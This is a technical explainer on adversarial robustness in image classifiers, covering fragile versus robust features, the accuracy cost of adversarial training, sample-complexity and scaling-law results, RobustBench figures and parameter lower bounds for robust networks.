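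Across 17 robust networks, the share of images that only the robust network classified correctly stayed between 3% and 5.3%, but the images differed from network to network. When two networks had the same design but different budgets, 40% to 47% of the images in their combined sets appeared in both. For networks with different designs, this overlap was typically below 15%, although two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 2%. Some of the differences are probably ordinary variation, since any two networks make somewhat different mistakes.

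The set changed even when the pair of networks stayed the same. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges of the images, 738 of the 2,140 images left the set and 873 others entered it. A slight crop may therefore stop a fragile cue in one image from misleading a network, while the network makes the same kind of mistake on another image.

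## How much accuracy do classifiers lose without fragile features?

The fixed-target experiment showed that a network trained on fragile features alone can classify photographs far better than chance. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that such features suffice for classification, but a classifier might do equally well without them. To find out whether it needs them, researchers can remove the fragile features, keep everything else, and measure how far standard accuracy falls.

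A feature can give high accuracy on its own and still be almost unnecessary. In the earlier example, with one strong feature x₁ and 10,000 weak ones, x₁ alone gives 95% accuracy. But removing it lowers the best classifier's accuracy only from 99.95% to 99.87%, because the weak features alone lead to nearly all the same predictions. Removing the weak features instead lowers accuracy to 95%.

The accuracy loss also depends on whether we retrain the classifier. If we replace the weak features with pure noise but keep the classifier that was best for the original data, its accuracy drops to 67% because it still gives the noise a large weight. This drop measures how much that classifier depends on the weak features. To measure how much accuracy any classifier must lose without them, we retrain without the weak features, and the new classifier uses x₁ to reach 95%.

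### Removing weak pixels from handwritten digits

Tsipras and colleagues ran the retraining test in a simple setting, a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens and treats each pixel as a feature. As the theory predicts, the classifier they trained adversarially with a budget of 0.2 gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold.

They then ranked the pixels by correlation and trained ordinary classifiers, without any attacks, on only the top-ranked pixels. Past a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness. A classifier restricted to a few strong pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. At least for a linear classifier, the weak pixels held information that the strong ones lacked.

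Researchers can delete a pixel completely without changing the others, but they can't remove fragile features from photographs as cleanly if those features overlap with robust ones, as Springer and colleagues argue. Researchers therefore mostly use adversarial training to remove the fragile features, and compare the resulting network with a standard one. Mouton and colleagues make a similar comparison on medical images.

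### Comparing robust and standard networks

As Tsipras and colleagues found, the robust network can win this comparison when training data are scarce.

The example suggests that this happens because a classifier has to learn from its training data which class each weak feature indicates. With 100 training inputs, the estimate of a weak feature's mean has a standard error of 0.1, more than three times the true mean of 0.03, so about 38% of the weak features seem to indicate the wrong class. A classifier that weights each weak feature by its estimated mean classifies only about 81% of new inputs correctly, which is worse than using x₁ alone. With 1,000 training inputs, the same method reaches 98%, so ignoring the weak features now reduces accuracy.

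Adversarial training with a small budget may not reduce accuracy, even with plenty of data. On the full MNIST training set, Tsipras and colleagues measured a standard accuracy of 99.3% when training without attacks and 99.4% when training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Accuracy fell to 99.0% at a budget of 0.2 and 97.4% at 0.3.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of 186 published robust networks with published figures for standard networks on the same data. The accuracies below are averages over all the robust networks, except in the last column, which covers only the 90 with a published standard accuracy for exactly the same design. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but has 100 classes.

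| Dataset and budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to a standard network of the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The measured loss depends heavily on the baseline. On ImageNet, robust networks score an average of 17.9 points below the best standard network of any design. Even when the robust and standard networks share a design, their training recipes often differ, and one robust ImageNet network scored 0.4 points above its baseline.

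### Why adversarial training is an imperfect removal

Adversarial training leaves many fragile features in place. The robust ImageNet networks in Bunzel's collection classify 73.1% of unmodified images correctly but only 46.7% under attack, so attacks within the budget overturn more than a third of their correct answers. Some of these attacks may weaken robust features enough to change a close decision, and others exploit bugs. But in Crawford and colleagues' measurements, most successful attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network at its training budget altered predictive features. A network that dropped all its fragile features might therefore lose more accuracy than these networks did.

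Adversarial training can also remove more information than robustness requires, so part of the usual accuracy loss is avoidable. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a method that restricts training perturbations so that they don't erase meaningful features. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it raised standard accuracy and kept or improved robust accuracy.

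At large budgets, the fragile features include ones that people use. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits to turn them into other digits. When the changes were made by hand within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, people agreed on a new digit in 88% of cases. The researchers then tested a network that was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within that budget. Its answers matched people's on only 12% of the hand-altered digits, because it had learned to ignore strokes that distinguish one digit from another. This is less of a concern for ImageNet, where replacing the main object in two sample photographs took ℓ2 changes of about 20, far beyond the usual budgets.

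The loss also depends on the network. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained networks of several sizes with the same settings. The networks' standard accuracies on ImageNet were as follows.

| ℓ2 budget in training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, four times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.8% | 75.8% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 69.2% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
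| 0.5 | 65.5% | 73.2% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 70.4% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 62.8% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 45.6% | 56.1% | 65.2% |

Adversarial training with a budget of 1 lowered the smallest network's accuracy by 7.5 points and the widest network's by only 2.4. All three networks learned from the same photographs, which contain the same fragile features, so discarding those features cannot be the only cause of the loss.

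### Which images account for the loss

A fall in accuracy is a net figure, so the robust network could be making a few extra mistakes and no new correct guesses, or many of both. The ImageNet comparison in *Natural Jammers* distinguishes these cases. Zhang and colleagues compared the robust ResNet-50s of Salman and colleagues with a standard ResNet-50 that had an accuracy of 76.15%.

| | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 3 |
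|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks right | 68.54% | 66.14% | 59.22% |
| Only the standard network right | 7.61% | 10.00% | 16.93% |
| Only the robust network right | 4.63% | 4.28% | 3.61% |
| Neither right | 19.22% | 19.57% | 20.24% |
| Robust network's standard accuracy | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% |

The budgets are ℓ2 norms. A budget of 1, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each colour value by about two thirds of one brightness step.

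At that budget, the robust network misclassifies 10.00% of images that the standard network gets right, and correctly classifies 4.28% that the standard network gets wrong. The difference, 5.72 points, necessarily equals the fall in accuracy from 76.15% to about 70.4%. Salman and colleagues' own standard network scored 75.80%, so about a third of a point of the fall comes from the choice of baseline. Chance in training typically shifts a ResNet-50's accuracy by about a tenth of a point. Both effects are small compared with the total fall.

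According to Zhang and colleagues, fragile cues help the standard network on the examples that only it classifies correctly and mislead it on the examples that only the robust network classifies correctly.

But two networks can disagree without such a reason. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) trained standard ResNet-50s several times on ImageNet, changing only the random choices. Accuracy was about 76% each time, yet any two networks gave different answers on 15.2% of images. From the paper's figures, each network was right where the other was wrong on about 4.5% of all images. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) did the same with the smaller ResNet-18. The table compares these results with those of Zhang and colleagues for a budget of 1.

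| Pair of networks | Only the first right | Only the second right |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard ResNet-50s | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Standard and robust ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 4.3% |
| Two standard ResNet-18s | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Standard and robust ResNet-18 | 12.3% | 4.9% |

A robust network thus corrects no more of a standard network's mistakes than a second standard network would. Because the robust network is less accurate overall, we should expect it to correct somewhat fewer. Yan and colleagues allow for this by dividing the share of images corrected by the share expected if the two networks made their mistakes independently. The ratio is 30% for two standard ResNet-18s and 26% for a standard and a robust one. For ResNet-50s, the ratios are 24% and 25%. The size of the second group is therefore no evidence that fragile cues mislead the standard network.

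The group also shrinks as the budget grows, from 4.63% to 3.61%. If it consisted mainly of images with misleading fragile cues, we might expect stronger training to help the network classify more of them correctly, although stronger training also removes evidence the network needs to do so.

### Filtering out fine detail

Zhang and colleagues tested their interpretation by removing fine detail from the images without retraining the networks. They split each image into patterns of different frequencies and deleted those that repeat more than a chosen number of times across the image's 224 pixels. The table gives the standard ResNet-50's accuracy on each group.

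| Group | Original images | Filtered images | Highest frequency kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the standard network right | 100% | 23.7% | 30 |
| Only the robust network right | 0% | 31.8% | 50 |
| Both right | 100% | 85.1% | 50 |

Removing fine detail eliminated most of the standard network's advantage on the first group and corrected almost a third of its mistakes on the second. The first figure comes from a stronger filter than the other two, so the rows are not directly comparable.

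Some of this would happen by chance. The standard network's own answers define the groups, so its accuracy can only fall on the first group and rise on the second. Any change that flips close decisions in both groups will produce both effects. Many of these decisions were close. On the second group, the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of only 52%.

The paper reports no control for this, but the retrained networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues provide a rough one. Without any filtering, a second standard network was right on about 19% of the images that the first got wrong. The figure should be higher for the second group, which contains only images that another network has already classified correctly. Chance could therefore account for much of the 31.8%.

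Fine detail is also only a stand-in for fragile features. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones on images without fine detail and worse on images with only fine detail, so fine detail and fragile features overlap. But the faint tint from the first section is fragile, and filtering out fine detail would not remove it. A sharp, high-contrast edge also contains the high frequencies that make up fine detail, yet it may be quite robust.

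Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail of images from the second group onto images that both networks had classified correctly. If the detail were evidence for the wrong class wherever it appeared, the new images should often get the same wrong label, but only 0.17% did. When they took an image apart and reassembled it from its own pieces, the network repeated its original mistake 99.9% of the time, so the procedure did not cause the low rate. They conclude that the detail misleads the network only in combination with the image it came from. However, the result would be much the same if the detail had never been evidence for the wrong class and the original decision had simply been close.

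The net loss is better supported than the account of individual images. When Zhang and colleagues cropped between 2% and 8% from the edges, many images changed groups, but the standard network's lead stayed between 5.7 and 5.9 points. Fragile features probably account for part of that lead, so they help on balance. They must also mislead the network on some images, because their correlation with the correct label is imperfect. To estimate how many, researchers could apply the same filter to images that one standard network gets wrong and another gets right. If clearly fewer than 31.8% of those recovered, the difference would be evidence that robust training removes misleading cues.

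## Could a robust classifier reach full accuracy without fragile features?

Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary images than standard ones, and it is unclear whether better training could close the gap. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues it can't, because the gap follows from the data and remains even with unlimited examples and a network of any size. Other researchers attribute the gap to too little training data, training methods that miss good solutions, or networks that are too small.

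| Cause of the loss | With more training data | With larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict in the data | Remains | Remains |
| Too little training data | Shrinks towards zero | May remain |
| A poor training method | May remain until the method changes | May remain until the method changes |
| Networks that are too small | Remains | Shrinks towards zero |

Several causes can act at once. A loss that shrinks and then levels off above zero would suggest a mixture.

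### How far apart the classes are

An accurate and robust classifier can't exist if an image of one class lies too close to an image of another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from every image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. They used the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset.

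| Dataset | Budget ε | Twice the budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues used small budgets for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet, but the distances are also more than twice the larger, more common budgets of 0.3 and 4/255.

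They then proved that such separation is enough for a classifier to be both robust and fully accurate. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. If an adversary moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier is still correct. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the perturbation usually allowed. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

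The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image that could belong to each class. A real classifier has only its training images, and a new picture of a cat may be closer to the training dogs than to the training cats.

The measurements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because data from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from that model, each with 10,000 weak features whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. Any two inputs from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature. That difference is over thirty times 0.12, which is twice the budget, yet no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy on this data.

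Yang and colleagues object that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model are not truly separated, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. This is true of the whole distribution, but a sample from the model also looks separated, and Yang and colleagues measured only samples of photographs. They add that the theorem needs a perturbation budget of at least twice the weak features' mean, whereas the usual budgets are far smaller than the distances they measured between images. But a feature's mean and the distance between two images are different quantities. In the sample just described, the mean is 0.03 and the distances exceed 4.

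They acknowledge that measurements on samples can't establish perfect accuracy on the full distribution, but still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets. In a narrow sense, this holds even for a test set sampled from the model, because we could draw a small region around each test input and assign the correct class to the whole region. But this requires the test labels, so no training method could find this classifier from the training data.

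### Robust on the training images only

Training results show where current methods fail. Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on training images and new images.

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 93.5% | 43.5% |

The network was large enough and optimised well enough to be accurate and robust on its training images, but it failed to generalise to new images. A standard network's accuracy fell much less, from 100% on training images to 93.8% on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which uses networks whose robustness can be proved mathematically, also attributes the difficulty to poor generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

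If generalisation is the problem, the usual ways of improving it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. On SVHN, it raised the standard accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout also raised the standard network's accuracy, to 96.7%, so a gap of 2.6 points in standard accuracy remained. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where standard accuracy rose by 0.2 points and robust accuracy by 3.7 with β = 6.

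Changing the training objective can have a similar effect. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a method that achieves both higher standard accuracy and higher robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, with the same network designs and datasets. At least part of the usual loss in accuracy therefore comes from the training method.

None of this rules out a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the data as well. A flexible network could also memorise a sample from the data model of Tsipras and colleagues and be robust on every training input. To distinguish such a conflict from a shortage of data, we need to know what happens as the training set grows.

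### Standard training can overlook a robust solution

Standard training may use fragile features even when robust ones are sufficient. An appendix by Ilyas and colleagues gives an example with two classes in a plane. Many boundaries separate the classes perfectly, and at least one is also perfectly robust. Ilyas and colleagues say that any standard loss leads to an accurate but fragile boundary, while robust training ignores the feature x₂ "despite its predictiveness" and finds the robust boundary.

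A numerical version shows how this can happen. Let x₁ vary between 0.5 and 1.5 in class +1 and between −1.5 and −0.5 in class −1. Let x₂ be 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1. The sign of either feature always gives the right class. If training minimises the squared difference between the classifier's score and the label, the best score is 10·x₂, which equals the label. Any weight on x₁ would add error, because x₁ varies within each class.

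An adversary with a budget of 0.2 can reverse x₂ in every input but can't change the sign of x₁. The standard classifier therefore has perfect standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy, while a classifier that uses x₁ is perfect on both. As in the model of Tsipras and colleagues with p = 1, robust training can drop the fragile feature without losing standard accuracy.

### How many examples robust learning needs

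A robust classifier can exist but need far more data to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two Gaussian classes with d features. The class means are opposite, each feature's mean typically has a magnitude of about 1, and the noise may be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d.

In this model, a single training example can be enough for 99% standard accuracy. Robust accuracy of 99%, for budgets up to a quarter of a typical mean, takes a number of examples proportional to

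$$\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

No learning method can reduce the number of examples needed by more than a factor of log d. Below that limit, the expected robust error is about one half, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer.

A single training example can be enough to classify unmodified inputs accurately when there are many features. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as its weights. With only one example, the weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier scores a new unmodified input. The score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

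An adversary with a budget of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, including those that are pure noise. With perfectly learned weights, this sum would be 10,000 and the score would stay positive. With weights learned from one example, the sum is about 40,700, so the adversary subtracts about 20,300 and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples reduces the sum to about 15,100 and raises robust accuracy to about 99.5%.

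How much data a classifier needs to become robust depends on the kind of data and on the classifier. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any small perturbation, so one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, a simple structure that colour photographs lack. When Schmidt and colleagues added a similar rounding step to a network, it needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust.

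On SVHN, a dataset of real images, Schmidt and colleagues found that standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as they added training images. Their theorems explain why robust accuracy is low when data are limited, but not why adversarial training should lower standard accuracy, since one example is already enough for high standard accuracy in their model.

### Correct extra data can raise standard error

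Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation of that loss in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They treat adversarial training as adding examples to the training set. If the perturbations don't change the true label, all the added examples are correctly labelled, and with unlimited data there is no trade-off. But they proved that when data is limited, such examples can still raise the error on ordinary inputs.

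The problem arises when many rules fit the training data, so the result depends on how the learner chooses among them. In the analysis, the learner predicts a number with a weighted sum. Of all the weights that fit every example, it chooses those with the smallest sum of squares.

In a simplified version of their example, y always equals x₁, and a second feature, x₂, is irrelevant. The learner has no informative examples yet, so it gives both features zero weight. We then add one correct example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the weight on x₁ closer to its true value of 1 but moves the weight on x₂ away from its true value of 0.

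Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary data. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 10, the new example raises the average squared error from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Further examples would eventually determine both weights correctly and remove the error.

Raghunathan and colleagues also illustrate the effect with a curve fitted to a staircase. An ordinary fit to a few points is a straight line that follows the overall slope. Adding nearby points on the same steps forces the curve to be flat around them, and it then misses the overall slope elsewhere.

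Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in error on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images between adversarial and standard training shrank as they used more labelled images. This suggests that the gap comes from a shortage of data rather than an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy. On MNIST, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy with small training sets but lost this advantage with larger ones. Raghunathan and colleagues describe theoretical work by Min and colleagues that may reconcile the two results. In that work, the accuracy lost to adversarial training against a weak adversary first grows and then shrinks as data increase, disappearing with unlimited data. The loss remains if the adversary is strong enough to change the correct label.

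### What unlabelled images repair

If the learner's inductive bias causes the loss of accuracy, information from unlabelled ordinary inputs could correct it. Raghunathan and colleagues analysed robust self-training, which others had proposed for improving robustness. The method first trains a standard network on the labelled images and uses it to label a larger set of unlabelled ones. It then trains a robust network on both sets.

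In the example above, unlabelled inputs would show that x₂ varies much more than x₁. The method chooses the weights that fit the added example while keeping predictions on ordinary inputs as close as possible to the original ones. These weights are 10/11 for x₁ and 1/11 for x₂, and they give an error of only 0.09. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method never has a higher standard error than the standard learner, and that its robust error is equally low.

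They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. All the networks below have the same design, a wide residual network known as WideResNet-28-10.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
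| Robust self-training, PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images raised both accuracies for both robust methods. They also helped the standard network, so the fair comparison is with standard self-training. With PGD, the accuracy loss fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. The remaining loss could reflect too few images, imperfect labels from the standard network, or a real conflict in the data.

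The effect of robust training on standard accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. Accuracy didn't fall when the adversary rotated and shifted images instead of slightly changing their pixels. Robust self-training reached 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for standard training of the same network without unlabelled images.

### More images and larger networks

Later researchers replaced collected images with generated ones. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer image generator and kept the rest of the training procedure almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a large network trained with 50 million images from this generator reached 93.3% standard and 70.7% robust accuracy. The previous best network of that design, trained with 100 million images from an older generator, had reached 88.7% and 66.1%.

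On CIFAR-100, a million images from the newer generator gave 70.2% and 38.7%, compared with 63.6% and 34.6% for a million from the older one. With 50 million images the figures rose to 75.2% and 42.7%.

The generators for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were trained only on those datasets' own training images, so the extra images included no new photographs. The gains must come from the variety the generators add and their built-in assumptions about what images look like. The original training sets evidently held more information about robust classification than earlier methods extracted.

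Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then tried to predict how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the results with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E.

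Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used 300 million generated images and reached 93.7% standard and 73.7% robust accuracy. Their fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect generated images. Coming close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The actual training run used a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes the same kind of network and training. They expect better methods to matter more than scale.

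### The current record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the best known results. It scores each network with AutoAttack and also reports the lower figure if someone has found a stronger attack. The table combines RobustBench's April 2026 rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with Bunzel's figures for ImageNet and for the best standard networks. The budgets are 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

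| Dataset and network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best standard network of any design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS (ensemble) | 95.2% | 69.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

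The ImageNet figure comes from AutoAttack alone and may be too high. MeanSparse adds a filtering step to a robust network, and stronger attacks lowered its scores on the CIFAR datasets by two to three points. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these results may not show what current methods can achieve.

Since Mądry and colleagues' network, robust classifiers have gained more than six points of standard accuracy and almost thirty points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A fixed trade-off between the two can't explain gains in both. On ImageNet, the robust networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% standard accuracy, 25 points below that year's best standard network. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, about 14 points below the best standard network of 2024.

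The size of the remaining accuracy gap depends on which standard network is used for comparison. The best single robust network on CIFAR-10 is almost six percentage points below the best standard network, but less than three points below the 96.4% that standard self-training achieved with a much smaller network. The gap has narrowed a lot but hasn't closed. These figures are consistent with either a gap that slowly shrinks to zero or a small permanent loss of accuracy.

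MixedNUTS has the highest standard accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table, but it combines a robust network with a standard one. Part of its accuracy probably comes from fragile features that the standard network uses.

Single robust networks probably keep some fragile features too, so their standard accuracy doesn't show how accurate a classifier could be without those features. So far, researchers have demonstrated correct answers that withstand the known attacks for only 73.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

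### When the attack changes what people see

Some of the remaining robust errors may not be errors. Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct only if it matches the original label, which assumes that no allowed perturbation changes what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best network with AutoAttack and showed people images that had fooled it. Some people also chose a class other than the original label. For example, one altered horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

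They estimate from this study that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked images. People would therefore score only about 90%, close to the level where the scaling curve flattens. The agreement is suggestive, but both numbers are rough because the first comes from a small group of people and the second from a long extrapolation.

The comparison also favours people. AutoAttack searches for the image change that is worst for the network, and people then see the changed image. Nobody searched for the worst change for each person, so people's 90% does not measure robust accuracy in the same sense as the network's 73.7%. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. This would make sense if robust networks rely more on the features that people use, because an attack would then have to change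 those features.

These images also weaken the argument from class separation. The nearest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than 50/255 apart, but a change of 8/255 can make a horse look like something else. The distances in a dataset therefore overstate how far apart the classes are among all the images people could recognise. Yang and colleagues themselves note that standard datasets are "quite clean" and mostly lack dogs that look like cats. A less carefully selected collection might contain more real conflicts.

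Attacks that change an image's apparent class can also cause problems in training. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer to people, adversarial training still labels the image "horse" and penalises the network for answering "deer". The network may then learn to ignore differences that people use to distinguish the two, and so misclassify some ordinary deer. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks learned to ignore such differences between handwritten digits at a larger perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend restricting attacks to changes that preserve an image's original class. If training followed the same rule, the network might regain some standard accuracy without relying on features that fail under changes people would ignore.

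## Is network capacity wasted on features that are then ignored?

A network that stops using fragile features might seem to have room to spare. In practice, adversarial training usually needs a larger network than standard training does. Talk of wasted capacity can refer to three different situations:

- A standard network stores fragile features that a robust network would not use.
- A robust network computes fragile features in its early layers, but its later layers ignore them.
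- A robust network uses part of its capacity to suppress fragile features.

The fragile features a standard network stores help it classify ordinary images, so they waste capacity only if the goal is robustness. The other two situations concern what happens inside robust networks, where there is much less evidence. Researchers also measure capacity in different ways, for instance by counting parameters or the dimensions of a layer, and a result about one measure may not hold for another.

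### Small networks that learn nothing

Mądry and colleagues trained a series of networks on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units, and each later network was twice as large as the last. Small networks learned to classify unmodified digits well under standard training, but after adversarial training with PGD they gave the same answer for every image.

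Under the loss function, this can be the best a small network can do. A network that always gives each digit a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and no attack can raise it. A network too small to bring its loss on attacked images below 2.30 does best by not distinguishing the digits at all.

In the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues, ignoring fragile features doesn't take a larger network, because the classifier just sets some weights to zero. But a network may need more capacity when one pixel contributes to both a robust and a fragile feature, because it then has to remove the small variations while keeping the large ones. Suppose that a pixel is either −1 or +1 and the adversary can shift it slightly. Rounding it back takes two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doing this for all 784 pixels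 of a digit takes 1,568 units, although a convolutional layer can reuse the same few parameters for every pixel. Mądry and colleagues argue more generally that a boundary that has to avoid a whole region around each image is more complicated than one that only has to separate the images.

However, part of the need for capacity comes from the training process. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) describes a small CIFAR-10 network that collapsed under ordinary adversarial training at all three learning rates tried, but not under a modified objective. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that pruning a large trained network, which means deleting many of its weights, can produce a small robust one. Small robust networks therefore exist, but training a small network at a constant budget often fails to find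 them. The paper recommends raising the budget gradually, which also made training succeed for the network of Ding and colleagues at 24/255.

Pruning also shows that a large robust network can contain capacity it no longer needs after training, but not that the deleted weights had anything to do with fragile features.

### A lower bound on parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly can take far more parameters than fitting it at all. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small Lipschitz constant means that small perturbations have small effects. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they showed that

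$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

for any function f in the model that fits the training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With 60,000 examples in 100 dimensions, 60,000 parameters may be enough to fit the labels, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least about 10. Bringing it down to about 1 takes at least six million parameters.

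The proof starts with a single function, chosen independently of the data. Under an assumption called isoperimetry, which holds for distributions such as Gaussians, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere when the number of dimensions d is large. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that it matches n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels.

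This bound is about memorising labels and has little bearing on storing features. Bubeck and Sellke show that the bound is close to the best possible by constructing a function that places a smooth bump around every training example, which takes n(d + 1) parameters because the function stores all the examples. They also note that the bound could be avoided by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise.

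Bubeck and Sellke compare the bound with the MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They read those results as showing that robust accuracy jumps from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reaches 95% at about three million. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an effective dimension of between 15 and 150. With that change, the bound is one to ten million parameters, which is roughly consistent with the MNIST results.

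For ImageNet they estimate that good robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with at most a billion in the robust networks of the time. This estimate depends heavily on the number of images and their effective dimension. They count 14 million images, but the usual thousand-class training set has about 1.3 million, which would lower the estimate tenfold. They also assume an effective dimension in the thousands, but cite another estimate of about 40. With 14 million images and 40 dimensions, the bound is about 560 million parameters.

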